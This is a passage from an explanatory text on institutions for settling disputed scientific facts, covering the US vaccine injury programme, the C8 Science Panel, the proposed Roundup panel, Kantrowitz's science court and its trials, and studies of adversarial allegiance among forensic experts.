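Special masters have much more power in the US vaccine injury programme, which Congress created in 1986 after lawsuits drove some manufacturers out of the market. Someone who believes that a covered vaccine injured them files a claim against the government in the Court of Federal Claims. A special master who works full-time on vaccine cases decides it without a jury. The government keeps a table of recognised injuries and the time within which each should appear. If a claim matches the table, the master presumes that the vaccine caused the injury unless the government proves otherwise. For any other injury, the claimant must show that the vaccine more likely than not caused it.

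A judge can set aside the master's factual findings only if they are arbitrary, capricious or an abuse of discretion, which is much weaker review than Rule 53 normally provides. In return, the programme pays reasonable legal costs even for unsuccessful claims, if they were brought in good faith and on a reasonable basis. This reduces the effect of unequal funding, which distorts ordinary contests between experts. A dissatisfied claimant can also reject the result and sue the manufacturer, although the Supreme Court ruled in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) that such suits cannot allege a defective design.

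The programme's largest challenge came when more than 5,000 families claimed that vaccines had caused their children's autism. Three special masters heard test cases on two theories. The first was that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine caused autism in combination with thimerosal, a preservative containing mercury, and the second was that thimerosal alone caused it. Each master separately decided one case on each theory. In February 2009 they rejected the first theory in all three cases, including *Cedillo v. Secretary of Health and Human Services*, and in March 2010 they rejected the second in all three. A federal appeals court upheld the decisions in the two cases that reached it.

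The decisions did not bind the other families, who could still offer new evidence, but most of their claims eventually failed. Later research supports the masters' conclusions. In a 2019 study of more than 650,000 Danish children, for example, Anders Hviid and colleagues found no increased risk of autism after the MMR vaccine. But as in the breast implant litigation, most scientists had reached the same conclusion before the masters ruled.

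The programme is also still open to political influence, even with specialist masters. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who has long argued that vaccines can cause autism, became US health secretary in 2025 and promised that July to fix what he called a broken programme. A health secretary can't overrule a special master, but can change the table of injuries after public consultation. Adding an injury would let future claimants win without proving causation, even if the masters' views on the science hadn't changed.

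### Three epidemiologists and a binding answer

DuPont's Washington Works plant in West Virginia contaminated local drinking water with PFOA, also called C8, a chemical used in making Teflon. Residents sued as a class, and a state court approved a settlement in February 2005. Lawyers for the two sides jointly chose three epidemiologists, Tony Fletcher, David Savitz and Kyle Steenland, to serve as the C8 Science Panel.

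For each disease, the panel had to decide whether there was a "probable link", which the settlement defined as a connection between C8 and the disease that more likely than not existed among class members. This was the ordinary civil standard of proof, not the stricter scientific one. If the panel found a link, DuPont could no longer deny that C8 could cause that disease in class members, though each plaintiff still had to prove specific causation. If it found none, class members gave up their claims over that disease.

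The settlement also paid for new evidence. Between August 2005 and July 2006, an independent company surveyed about 69,000 people living near the plant and collected their blood. The Vermont Department of Health reports that their blood averaged 83 micrograms of PFOA per litre, compared with 2 to 5 in the general population. The panel carried out its own studies of the community and published them in scientific journals.

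Its *Probable Link Evaluation of Cancer* (2012) found a link with testicular and kidney cancer but not with the other cancers it considered. Its *Probable Link Evaluation of Autoimmune Disease* (2012) found a link with ulcerative colitis but not with lupus, rheumatoid arthritis or multiple sclerosis. The panel also linked C8 to thyroid disease, high cholesterol and high blood pressure in pregnancy. The last reports appeared in October 2012, more than seven years after the settlement, and people who were already ill had to wait.

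Juries found for the plaintiffs in the first few trials over the six linked diseases. The lawyers could concentrate on individual illnesses and DuPont's conduct because nobody had to prove again that C8 could cause the disease. In 2017, DuPont and its former subsidiary Chemours settled the pending suits, which covered about 3,500 people, for about $671 million.

The result was harsher for people with other diseases. Hill Peterson Carper Bee & Deitzler, a law firm that represented the residents, says on its page *The C8 Science Panel* that the panel "definitively excluded" any link between C8 and those diseases. That overstates the science, because the panel would have had to report no probable link whether it thought a link was 40% likely or 1% likely. The settlement treated findings of "probable link" and "no probable link" alike as final.

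### The Roundup proposal

In June 2020 the chemical company Monsanto, which Bayer had bought, tried to use a similar panel for future lawsuits over its weedkiller Roundup. It had lost three trials to people who blamed Roundup for non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a blood cancer. The proposed class included people who had the disease but hadn't sued, and Roundup users who might develop it later.

According to Lieff Cabraser's *Motion for Preliminary Approval of Class Settlement* (2020), five scientists would have had four years to decide whether Roundup more likely than not could cause the disease and, if so, above what dose. The parties would have chosen the members by agreement or through an outside body. Failing that, each side would have picked two, and those four would have picked the fifth. Nobody who had worked as an expert in the litigation could have served. Class members could not have sued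 while the panel worked, and they would have given up any claim to punitive damages, which punish a defendant beyond compensating the plaintiff.

The motion argued that a careful answer from independent scientists would stop outcomes from depending on "the luck of the jury pool". The panel would have reviewed existing studies, on which government and international agencies already disagreed, rather than doing its own research as the West Virginia panel did. Its value would therefore have come from settling that disagreement.

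Within two weeks, Judge Vince Chhabria questioned in *Pretrial Order No. 214* (2020) whether the law allowed judges and juries to hand over the causation question, even if both sides agreed. He also couldn't see why a class member would want to exchange a jury for the panel when juries were awarding large sums to plaintiffs. He doubted that a migrant farmworker, or a part-time employee of a small gardening business, would hear about the settlement in time to opt out.

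The doubt about notice is the most damaging, because delegating a jury's question depends on consent. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, filed a brief based on the constitutional right to a civil jury. People can waive such rights, and Ferleger (2004) cites Supreme Court authority that they can even waive the right to have a federal judge preside. It is much harder to say that people waived a right by not answering an advertisement about a disease they didn't have. The West Virginia class also included people who never took part personally, but they lived in a known area and tens of thousands of them gave blood.

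Chhabria also worried about new research. He imagined the panel deciding in 2023 that Roundup doesn't cause cancer, a reliable study undermining that answer in 2028, and a user falling ill in 2030. The panel could ask to consider new evidence while it was working, but its answer would still bind that user. HarrisMartin reported that the plaintiffs' lawyers withdrew the motion on 8 July, two days after his order.

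They returned in 2021 with a seven-member panel whose opinion would serve only as evidence at trial. A brief published by Stanford Law School (2021) called it "juror-baffling". Chhabria rejected the new deal in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 235* (2021), mainly because it offered too little to people who weren't yet ill. He accepted that an advisory panel didn't look like a great concession if its inquiry was fair. But plaintiffs were winning the contest between experts, and an opinion endorsed by the court could greatly reduce their chances and the value of their claims.

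His task was to protect the class, so he didn't have to decide whether the panel would be more accurate than a jury. Even a procedure that makes verdicts more accurate can hurt the side that is winning without it.

| Procedure | Who answers | Force of the answer | Protection for the parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talc special master | A retired judge | Recommendation | The judge considers objections |
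| Vaccine programme | A special master | Decides the claim | Limited review; the claimant can reject the result and sue |
| C8 panel | Three epidemiologists | Binds both sides on whether C8 can cause each disease | Joint selection; individual causation stays open |
| Roundup panel, 2020 | Five scientists | Would have bound both sides | Class members could opt out |
| Roundup panel, 2021 | Seven scientists | Evidence at trial | Class members could opt out or dispute the opinion at trial |

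A settlement that let either side reopen a finding when a major new study appeared would weaken the finality that persuades companies to pay for a panel. It would also give each side a reason to sponsor the study it needed. But waiting for conclusive studies of people would have held up the residents' claims for more than a decade. In 2023, eleven years after the C8 panel reported, the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified PFOA as carcinogenic to humans but still rated the evidence from studies of kidney and testicular cancer in people as "limited".

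## The science court: the proposal, its trials and its critics

The C8 panel could settle a question because both sides of a lawsuit had agreed to accept its answer. Officials deciding whether to license a nuclear reactor or ban a pesticide rarely have such an agreement. Scientists contradict each other at hearings and in the newspapers, and nobody has the job of finding out who is right about the facts. Arthur Kantrowitz, a physicist who ran an American research laboratory, proposed the science court in 1967 to do that job.

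### Kantrowitz's argument

Kantrowitz was concerned with what he called "mixed decisions", which combine new science with moral and political choices. An early example was whether to build supersonic airliners that might damage the ozone layer. That decision required both a scientific estimate of how much ozone the exhaust would destroy and a moral and political judgment about whether faster travel was worth the extra skin cancer. In *Science Court*, Jurs (2010) explains that Kantrowitz wanted a way to establish the facts when a government has to act before scientists agree.

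Governments usually asked a committee of scientists for advice. Kantrowitz objected that committee members often arrived with their minds made up and didn't have to defend their advice in public. An adviser who dislikes supersonic aircraft may let that bias the estimate of ozone loss. A politician can then present a political choice as something that science requires.

He wanted scientists to deal with the factual part of a decision separately from the rest. Some would argue and others would judge, since someone arguing for a position can hardly assess it objectively. The judges would publish their findings so that others could use them and hold the judges to account. In 1975 he added cross-examination by expert opponents.

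He also wanted scientists to accept a new rule of conduct, which Field (2000), in *Pursuing Transparency through Science Courts*, considers central to the proposal. Any scientist who tells the public or officials about facts that bear on policy should be ready to answer questions in public, including from expert opponents. Scientists could still make reassuring or alarming claims to a Senate committee or a newspaper, but they would then have to defend them to someone able to spot a weak claim.

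Allan Mazur, a sociologist with degrees in physics and engineering, had the same idea independently after studying disputes over nuclear power and fluoridation. In *The Science Court*, Mazur (1993) recalls that the experts in such disputes talked past each other. He thought scientist-judges could say whether a dose of radiation would cause a certain number of cancers, but had no special authority to say how many cancers a society should accept in exchange for electricity.

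### The 1976 procedure

President Gerald Ford's administration created a task force on the idea, with Kantrowitz as chair and Mazur as a member. The task force published a detailed procedure in *Science* in August 1976.

The organisers would first choose an issue in which an important public decision depended on disputed facts, such as whether a new power line would harm people living nearby. They would invite interested groups to propose how they would argue each side, then select one group per side, much as a government agency selects contractors. A case manager would lead each side. The task force wanted the National Science Foundation to pay for the first case.

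The organisers would also appoint a panel of scientist-judges and a referee to run the proceedings. The task force suggested a scientist as referee, with a lawyer to advise, so that scientists would keep full responsibility for the procedure.

Next, the case managers would turn the issue into factual statements and exchange them. Each statement would have to be specific enough to test, such as "People who live within 50 metres of the line for five years will have higher blood pressure than similar people elsewhere" rather than "The line is dangerous". Each case manager would accept or challenge the other's statements, and the referee would try to mediate disagreements, often by persuading one side to reword a claim. Mazur considers the resulting list of agreed facts the task force's most important addition to the earlier proposals. It resembles the joint report that experts write before giving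 concurrent evidence.

Statements still in dispute would go to a public hearing. The case managers would present their evidence, and each could cross-examine the other side fully. The judges would then publish a report that listed the statements both sides accepted, gave findings on the disputed ones and identified those the evidence could not settle. They could suggest research to fill the gaps, but they could not recommend a policy.

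The task force hoped the science court would give officials a defensible technical basis for urgent decisions, but had "no illusions that this procedure will arrive at the truth". Kantrowitz (1977) adds in *Science Court Experiment* that any finding would stand only until new evidence appeared.

### Why the judges would come from another field

Someone who has studied electromagnetic fields for ten years probably has an opinion about power lines, and may have published it. Kantrowitz therefore wanted judges from neighbouring disciplines, who would have no stake in the answer but could read a graph or notice that a study lacked a proper comparison group. The opposing sides would supply the specialised knowledge.

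Critics doubted that a science court could find judges who were both competent and impartial. According to Jurs, Richard Talbott objected that anyone competent to understand the dispute would already hold firm views on it. Dorothy Nelkin thought it impossible to find judges without a predisposition. The breast implant litigation suggests they were too pessimistic, since the court there recruited capable scientists from neighbouring fields. But those scientists took about two years to produce their report, and a science court advising on an urgent decision might have only months.

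### Support and collapse

Kantrowitz called his proposal the Institution for Scientific Judgment. A journalist renamed it the "science court" in February 1976, and *The New York Times* illustrated the idea with laboratory instruments in judges' robes. Mazur thinks the name did lasting damage because it reminded people of the authorities who had condemned Galileo.

Even so, about 250 scientists, lawyers, officials and reporters attended a meeting on the proposal in Leesburg, Virginia, that September. The anthropologist Margaret Mead arrived as the proposal's best-known critic but ended up endorsing a trial. By January 1977 the leaders of 28 scientific organisations had also endorsed one. Both presidential candidates had expressed support, but Jimmy Carter's administration let the idea drop. Kantrowitz concluded that politicians would praise new procedures but wouldn't help create an institution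 they might not be able to control.

Late in 1977, the economist James Miller knew of no regulatory agency that had acted on the task force's recommendation. In *Regulators and Experts*, he proposed a cheaper alternative, letting experts cross-examine other experts at ordinary agency hearings. More than half of the 22 federal agencies he checked prohibited this, and only the International Trade Commission did it often. Australian courts later adopted a similar practice, known as concurrent evidence.

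### The Minnesota power line

The science court's best chance of a full trial came in western Minnesota, where two utilities planned a 172-mile high-voltage line. According to *US and Japan discuss joint fusion projects*, a 1978 news round-up in Physics Today, federal agencies refused to let the line follow the interstate highways because it would look unsightly, and state agencies ruled out wildlife areas. The utilities then proposed to run it diagonally across farmers' fields.

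After Rudy Perpich became governor in December 1976, his staff sorted the farmers' complaints into three issues: compensation, whether the utilities had followed the law, and health and safety. They thought the courts and the legislature could deal with the first two. In March 1977, Perpich publicly proposed a science court for health and safety. Officials at the National Science Foundation and the Ford Foundation said they were willing to pay for it.

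The utilities wanted the court to consider only health and safety. The farmers also wanted it to consider whether the line was needed, where else it could go, how it would affect farming and whether the utilities should have the power to take land. They wanted the governor to be the judge instead of a panel of scientists. Perpich rejected both of the farmers' demands in the spring of 1978, and the court never met.

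The farmers' movement had not opposed the idea outright. The Minnesota Historical Society's *Power Line Controversy* describes a December 1977 issue of the movement's newsletter in which some articles called for a halt to construction and a science court evaluation. But two academics, Barry Casper and Paul Wellstone, interviewed protesters and concluded that their main objection was to losing land without their consent for a public need they doubted. The farmers had emphasised health partly because the official process gave them a way to raise it, and partly because an uncertain threat helps to organise a protest.

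One of Perpich's assistants disagreed, saying that health and safety were by far the main issues people had raised. Casper was not neutral either, since he later ran for lieutenant governor in support of the farmers' cause, on a ticket opposing Perpich. Both accounts could be true, because people tend to voice the complaints that officials are prepared to hear.

Kantrowitz replied that a science court could also have examined the factual basis of the wider issues. This is a good answer to part of the farmers' complaint, because whether the region would run short of electricity without the line is a factual question, and so is the cost of another route. Perpich might have kept the farmers involved by adding such questions to the agenda. But no scientist could have told them whether a shortage would justify taking their land.

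Banks (1980), in *Science Court Proposal in Retrospect*, drew a more pessimistic lesson from the case. Banks thought a science court could help with narrow regulatory questions on which scientists disagree, but not once a controversy has reached the public.

### The board of inquiry on aspartame

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) came closer to holding a science court when it reviewed aspartame, the sweetener that G.D. Searle sold as NutraSweet. The agency approved aspartame in July 1974, but objectors soon asked for a hearing. According to an FDA timeline, they pointed to the number of brain tumours in rats that had eaten aspartame. They also argued, from a small study of monkeys, that one of aspartame's components could cause convulsions and intellectual disability. In December 1974 the agency proposed a Public Board of Inquiry, and a year later it suspended the approval while the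 board and an audit of Searle's studies went ahead.

Three university scientists sat on the board, which heard the evidence in early 1980. According to the GAO, the audit office of Congress, they found that aspartame did not cause brain damage, but thought the studies had not conclusively shown that it didn't cause brain tumours. They recommended against approval until there was more research. Kantrowitz's judges would have reported the state of the evidence and left the recommendation to somebody else.

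The decision fell to Arthur Hull Hayes, a pharmacologist and the new FDA commissioner. UPI (1987) reports that the board's vote had been 3–0 and that Hayes's advisers were divided. Three statisticians on his six-member team thought Searle had not proved aspartame's safety with "reasonable certainty". One of them, Satya Dubey, called the tumour data "worrisome". Hayes approved aspartame in July 1981, less than three months after taking office. An FDA statement says agency scientists had reviewed the record extensively before he did.

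Hayes and the board may have disagreed partly about the facts. His published decision, the FDA's *Aspartame* (1981), includes a section on how often brain tumours arise spontaneously in the type of rat that Searle used. This rate affects how a result should be interpreted. Three tumours among 300 treated rats would be the expected number if 1% of untreated rats develop such tumours, but ten times the expected number if only 0.1% do.

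The outcome also depended on the burden of proof. Searle had to show that aspartame was safe, so weak evidence counted against approval. If the objectors had needed to show that it was dangerous, the board's doubts about the tumour studies would have favoured Searle. An official who rejects a panel's advice isn't necessarily wrong, and later research has not confirmed the board's concern about brain tumours. But when a panel has no binding power, one person with less time to study the evidence can overrule it, even if its answer is clear.

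### Trials in fusion research and breast screening

A similar procedure worked more smoothly for an agency that controlled both sides. In the spring of 1977, US energy officials used it to compare eleven designs for fusion reactors because they thought ordinary peer review would take too long. Scientists defended each design, usually one they had helped develop, while critics looked for weaknesses. A panel scored each design on its physics, engineering and value as a reactor.

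James Decker, who led the organising committee, was generally pleased. He said that some critics hadn't understood their role or taken it seriously enough, but that others came to accept a design when its advocates produced convincing evidence. A hired expert in a lawsuit can seldom risk doing that. Kantrowitz pointed out that the department, unlike Minnesota's governor, had the power to impose the procedure.

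The trial departed from his design in two ways. The panel included plasma physicists, who were judging work in their own field, and it rated how desirable each reactor would be, which mixes facts with preferences. The participants also shared an employer or funder and wanted fusion research to succeed. Their good behaviour is therefore weak evidence of how a utility and a group of angry farmers would behave.

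In 1977 the editor of a leading cancer journal proposed a science court to settle when women should have routine X-ray screening for breast cancer. He reported that the possibility alone pushed the medical societies to agree on guidelines. But he was judging the effect of his own proposal, and the societies might have agreed without it.

### Mazur's experiment

Mazur tested the early steps of the procedure on a dispute over power lines in New York State. Robert Becker and Andrew Marino, who worked at a veterans' hospital in Syracuse, said electromagnetic fields from the lines might harm people. Four other experts argued that the lines were safe. The two sides had taken part in the same public hearings for three years with almost no direct contact.

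In *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values*, Mazur, Marino and Becker (1981) describe how Mazur, acting as referee, wrote to all six experts asking them to help him list the disputed facts. Only Becker and Marino supplied a list. Most of the other experts criticised its three claims as vague and untestable.

| Original claim | Problem |
|---|---|
| The fields can cause biological effects in people | "Biological effects" covers almost anything, and nobody can prove that no effect is possible |
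| Fields from high-voltage lines are likely to cause such effects | Nobody had said what would count as "likely" |
| Nobody can show that any likely effect is harmless | To refute it, an opponent would have to prove that no hazard exists |

Becker and Marino then rewrote their list. They now claimed that people exposed to a particular design of line for as little as five years would be more likely to differ from similar people in their growth, stress, behaviour, and nervous and cardiovascular systems. They gave example measures for each, such as height, blood pressure and reaction time. A researcher could test these claims by comparing two groups of people.

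Three of the four opponents replied. Two found the new claims specific enough to disagree with. The third still thought them "almost impossible to judge" and asked for the strength of the field and a complete list of measurements. The list was important because the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of measurements. If a researcher compares two identical groups on 20 independent measures and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Without a complete list, Becker and Marino could also have answered any negative result by proposing another measurement.

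The exchange also cleared up a misunderstanding. Becker and Marino had believed that an opponent considered biological effects from weak fields impossible, but he told Mazur he had never held this view.

The experts who defended the power lines refused to go on to a debate. One called the adversary approach "anti-science", and another dismissed Marino's arguments as sophistry. Some feared that a public hearing would give their critics credibility, or that an untried court might contradict established bodies such as the National Academy of Sciences. Becker and Marino had more to gain from a hearing because they were challenging the accepted view.

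Mazur's later account is slightly more favorable. He recalled in 1993 that the opponents had generally found the second list much improved, and that he stopped because he had already shown that the factual issues could be isolated. The experiment involved only one dispute and a list from one side, and he wrote it up with two of the participants. But it shows that a referee with no power over hostile experts can turn vague accusations into testable claims.

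### The university hearings

Kantrowitz later ran a few informal hearings at the University of California, Berkeley, and at Dartmouth College. They dealt with the health effects of chemicals that had leaked at Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State, and with whether President Reagan's "Star Wars" missile defence system could work. The hearings were run like seminars, except that participants could not discuss policy. Students, professors and members of the public attended, and most seemed to find the hearings educational.

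Mazur concluded from these hearings and his own experiment that opposing experts typically misunderstood each other and disagreed about fewer facts than anyone had expected. He found that some disputes disappeared when one side reworded an exaggerated claim, and that the few that remained were always impossible to resolve, usually because nobody had the necessary data.

This led him to conclude, to his surprise, that a science court doesn't need judges if all they would report is that nobody yet knows the answer. A referee could help the two sides list what they agree and disagree about, and officials could use the lists. Having no judges would also reassure people who feared an all-powerful scientific tribunal.

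Field objected to leaving the judges out because the side that benefits from the existing situation has little reason to negotiate unless it might otherwise face an unwelcome ruling. Mazur's own experience supports this. In every dispute, the side that was losing the political fight wanted to take part, while the winning side had to be prodded. A judge may therefore be useful even if the judge only ever says that the evidence for a claim is inadequate.

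### Can anyone separate facts from values?

Many critics thought the science court wrongly assumed that facts could be separated from values. Casper argued that deciding which questions are significant already involves political values, and the Minnesota farmers would have agreed. A 1993 report issued under Vice President Al Gore dismissed the proposal, largely because of doubts that scientific issues could be separated from policy.

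The philosopher Cranor (1993) gave the most careful version of this objection in *Science Courts, Evidentiary Procedures and Mixed Science-Policy Decisions*. He accepted that people can separate facts from values in many disputes, but argued that this is much harder when the question is whether a chemical causes cancer, because any standard of proof reflects a judgement about which mistakes are worse.

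Suppose researchers find 15 cases of a certain cancer among a factory's workers, when they would normally expect ten. If the chemical used there is harmless, chance alone would produce 15 or more cases about 8% of the time. By convention, scientists usually want this figure to be below 5%, which would take at least 16 cases. A science court that followed the convention would report that nobody had shown the chemical to cause cancer. The table shows what happens under different standards, using the usual formula for counts of rare events.

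| Cases required to call the chemical harmful | Chance of condemning a harmless chemical | Chance of clearing a chemical that increases cases by half |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5% | 57% |
| 15 | 8% | 47% |
| 13 | 21% | 27% |

The 15 cases alone don't determine which row to use. If the chemical is as likely to be harmful as harmless, someone who thinks missing a real hazard is three times as bad as a false alarm should choose 13 cases from these three standards, while someone who thinks a false alarm is three times as bad as missing a real hazard should choose 16. Researchers have good reason to be strict, because a false discovery can mislead others for years, but a health agency may reasonably worry more about leaving people exposed.

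The strict standard also favors one side or the other, depending on the law. Many laws allow a chemical to stay on sale until an agency shows that it is risky, so a report of "not proven" helps the manufacturer. Cranor feared that the public would also take it to mean "safe". Under the rules for new food additives, the manufacturer has to prove safety, so the same report would hurt the manufacturer.

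A science court can avoid much of this problem by not choosing a standard. It could report that researchers found 15 cases where they expected 10, that chance alone would produce at least 15 about 8% of the time, and that a study of this size would often miss a real increase. Both sides could accept all three statements. The official would then apply whatever standard the law requires and have to defend that choice openly.

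Mazur made a similar reply. He admitted that values influence all human discussion, but thought a referee needed to remove only those that divide the two sides. If everyone agrees that cancer is bad, that value can affect the choice of what to measure without doing harm. Kantrowitz (1995), in *The Separation of Facts and Values*, conceded that deciding to separate facts from values is itself a value judgement, but still insisted that "you can better separate facts and values if you try".

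Cranor expected such reports to be of little use. If scientists removed every disputed assumption, he thought, only a few experts would understand what was left. In a bitter dispute, the two sides might agree only on how many rats developed tumours. They would still disagree about what a much smaller dose does to people, which is often what an official most needs to know.

Even so, a short list of agreed facts is better than none. If both sides accept that the treated rats had more tumours, neither can keep denying it in public. The official also learns that the decision depends on how to extrapolate from rats to people, and can ask for research on that point or choose a cautious assumption and say so. The list helps much less when people disagree about which questions to ask, because it can be entirely true and still leave out what they care about.

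### Authority, cost and delay

Some critics feared that a science court's findings would carry too much authority. The environmental scientist Barry Commoner called it "a very serious attempt to reintroduce authoritarianism in science". Others worried that less prominent scientists would not dare to challenge the findings, that people would drop the careful qualifications when repeating them, and that researchers with minority views would lose their funding. Kantrowitz's rule that a finding lasts only until new evidence appears partly addresses these concerns, but it doesn't help a researcher who can't get the money to produce that evidence.

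Others objected to borrowing methods from lawyers, because adversaries try to win instead of looking for the truth, and a fair hearing doesn't guarantee an accurate result. Formal hearings can also take a very long time. Field cites an American dispute over whether peanut butter should contain 87.5% or 90% peanuts, which lasted more than ten years and filled over 7,700 pages of transcript. Cranor thought that agencies already assessed chemicals much too slowly and that a science court would make them slower. Both problems are good reasons to save the full procedure for a few large questions and use only the exchange of written statements for the rest.

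### Later revivals

Lawyers took up the name and some of the aims, but mostly wanted a court that would decide cases. In 1981 William Luneburg and Mark Nordenberg suggested juries of college graduates or tribunals of experts for complex lawsuits. Later that decade Troyen Brennan proposed an expert panel for disputes over hazardous substances. Jurs wanted Congress to create a federal Court of Scientific Jurisdiction for the most difficult technical cases. In *Redesigning the Science Court*, Sevier describes moving complex scientific cases to a specialised court as controversial. Judges on such a court would have to apply the law as well as find facts, which would abandon the separation that Kantrowitz considered essential.

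The political scientist Zeynep Pamuk proposes a science court that deliberately doesn't separate the science from the policy decision. Scientists would argue for two sides of a policy question, such as whether to impose a strict lockdown during a pandemic, and would question each other. A jury of randomly chosen citizens would then recommend one of the policies. Pamuk told Undark in *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts* (2022) that people can't debate the science apart from how they intend to use it. She also considered a court made up only of scientists elitist.

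In *What Happens When the Scientists Disagree?*, Pamuk supports the proposal with an example from 1976, the year of the task force's report. After a small outbreak of swine flu at an army base, American officials decided to vaccinate the whole population. About 40 million people had the vaccine, but no pandemic came, and the vaccine was associated with a higher risk of a nerve disorder. A later inquiry found that the scientific advisers had been overconfident and had suppressed dissent to preserve a consensus. Pamuk thinks a public hearing would bring such doubts into the open.

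Gavi's *Could 'Science Courts' help build public trust?* also recommends science courts and citizens' juries to restore confidence in science. A citizens' jury solves the Minnesota problem, since it can discuss what people value as well as what scientists know. But it brings back the difficulty that Kantrowitz wanted scientist-judges to overcome, because jurors who cannot evaluate the experts' reasons may choose the more persuasive side. Pamuk agrees that jurors would need better scientific education, though not a doctorate.

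A private debate about the origin of COVID-19 came closer to Kantrowitz's design. Rootclaim, a company that analyses disputed questions using probability calculations, had concluded that the virus probably escaped from a laboratory. It offered to bet $100,000 that it could defend this conclusion, and Peter Miller, who had studied the question independently, accepted. The two sides agreed on two judges with scientific training. In three long sessions before them, they debated the early cases around a market in Wuhan, the virus's genetic sequence and how to combine the evidence. In February 2024 both judges decided in Miller's favour, finding that the virus had more likely spread naturally from animals.

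The judges had to answer a factual question and did not recommend a policy. Both sides also took part willingly, which no official had managed to arrange in Minnesota. But Rootclaim kept its conclusion after losing, and criticised the judges' reasoning and the live format. The judges' agreement can't show that they were right, because nobody has established where the virus came from. In January 2025 the CIA said, with low confidence, that a research-related origin was more likely.

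## Whether neutral appointment or joint hearing makes experts less partisan

Opposing experts can disagree along party lines for three reasons. Lawyers may choose experts who already agree with them. An expert may drift towards the client's position after being hired, which psychologists call adversarial allegiance. Or an expert may have a conviction that would be the same whichever side paid.

Suppose the government takes over a building and must compensate the owner. Five honest valuers would put it at $4 million, $4.5 million, $5 million, $5.5 million and $6 million. The owner's lawyer calls the highest and the government's lawyer calls the lowest, so even without any bias the two experts are $2 million apart. If each then adjusts the figure by $200,000 in the client's favour, the gap grows to $2.4 million. A court that picks a valuer by lot removes both the lawyers' choice and the bias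 towards a client, but it may still pick the one who sincerely values the building at $4 million. A joint hearing keeps the lawyers' two valuers, so even if it removed all the bias, they would still be $2 million apart unless one persuaded the other.

| Source of partisanship | Court-appointed or single joint expert | Joint hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers choose sympathetic experts | Removes one-sided choice, though somebody still has to choose | Leaves it, unless lawyers start choosing differently |
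| The expert drifts towards the client | Removes it, since neither side is the client | Might restrain it, if experts fear looking foolish in front of a colleague |
| The expert's own conviction | Leaves it, and may hide it if nobody else testifies | Leaves it, but a rival can challenge it |

### Who takes the work

Experts also choose their clients. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 American forensic psychologists whether they would evaluate a defendant who could face the death penalty. 140 would work for any of the prosecution, the defence or the court, and 42 would work for none of them. Another 18 would refuse only the prosecution, or would work only for the defence, and six would work only for the court. Nobody would work only for the prosecution. The 18 who favoured the defence supported the death penalty less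 than the 140 who would work for anyone, averaging 2.0 against 3.3 on a nine-point scale.

Court appointment doesn't entirely prevent this sorting. The 42 psychologists who said they would refuse all such work opposed the death penalty more strongly than the rest (2.7 versus 3.2), so a judge could choose only from a group slightly more favourable to it. But the difference is small, and Neal asked psychologists what they would do, so their answers may not match what they do in practice.

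Reformers hope that lawyers who expect a joint hearing will hire less partisan experts, while Edmond fears they will hire more stubborn ones. A team led from John Jay College in New York tested this by giving lawyers the CVs of six experts who differed in expertise and bias. According to the team's project report, published by Grantome, the lawyers rated the most biased experts as the most desirable, but 56% hired a highly credible expert with little bias. Their choices did not differ when they expected a joint hearing, so the study supports neither view.

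### An experiment with a fake client

Records of real cases can't easily show whether experts drift toward the side that hires them or lawyers choose experts who already favour their side. In 23 Texas trials over whether to confine sex offenders after their sentences, the prosecution's experts gave the offenders higher psychopathy scores than the defence's experts did. Short (2024), in *An Empirical Test of the Adversarial Allegiance Effect When Evaluating Interrogation Coerciveness*, gives the effect size as d = 1.03, so the two averages differed by slightly more than the typical spread of scores within a group. But the lawyers might have hired experts who already tended to score harshly or leniently.

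In a study published in 2013 as *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, the psychologists Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini, Lucy Guarnera and Katrina Rufino assigned experts to sides at random. They offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists two days of free training in return for a day of paid work. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that 118 people from 15 states signed up, and all but ten came back about three weeks later.

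Each expert then spent about 15 minutes with a lawyer, who told half of them that he represented the prosecution and the other half the defence. As a prosecutor, he said that the offenders his office brought to trial were more likely than others to reoffend. As a defence lawyer, he said that not every sex offender poses a high risk. He also hinted at future work, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*. The experts earned $400 for what they believed was a real job, but they were all scoring the same three or four offenders from old case files. Four experts guessed the truth, so the researchers discarded their results, which left about 100 experts.

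The experts used two standard instruments. The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) gives a score out of 40 and requires the expert to judge such things as whether an offender is superficially charming. The Static-99R, which estimates the risk of reoffending, is more structured and leaves less to judgement.

On the PCL-R, the prosecution's experts scored the three main offenders about three points higher than the defence's did. Short gives effect sizes of 0.55 to 0.85. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert 65% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% without allegiance. On the Static-99R, the effect sizes were only 0.14 to 0.42, which correspond to 54% to 62%. *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe has hired them* (2013) reports that this difference was statistically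 significant for one offender out of four.

The researchers also compared every prosecution expert with every defence expert, and in 29% of pairings the prosecution expert gave a PCL-R score more than six points higher. Boccaccini told Pacific Standard that normal variation should produce such a gap in fewer than 3% of pairings. Comparing these figures overstates the effect of allegiance, because experts on the same side also disagreed widely. For one offender, the prosecution experts' scores ranged from about 12 to 35 and the defence experts' from about 17 to 34.

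A three-point difference with an effect size of 0.7 implies a typical spread of about 4.3 points within each side. With that much spread, experts with no allegiance would produce a gap of more than six points in the same direction in about 16% of pairings. Allegiance therefore roughly doubled the number of gaps this large.

The spread also limits what a court could gain by appointing one of these experts. The court would avoid a drift of a few points, but its choice of expert could still move the score by ten points or more. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, treat such personal differences as a separate source of unreliability and cite evidence of them in real assessments of sanity and fitness for trial. Hawaii's courts appoint three independent evaluators in felony cases, and The Jury Expert's *Forensic mental health evaluations* (2013)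 points out that allegiance is unlikely to explain any disagreement among them.

### What causes the drift

Because the experts were assigned at random, the lawyers' choice of experts cannot explain the 2013 result. The experts' prior attitudes are also an unlikely explanation, both because of the random assignment and because the two groups had similar views on the laws for confining sex offenders. The researchers looked for traits that made some experts more susceptible but found none, and the result was not due to a few extreme partisans.

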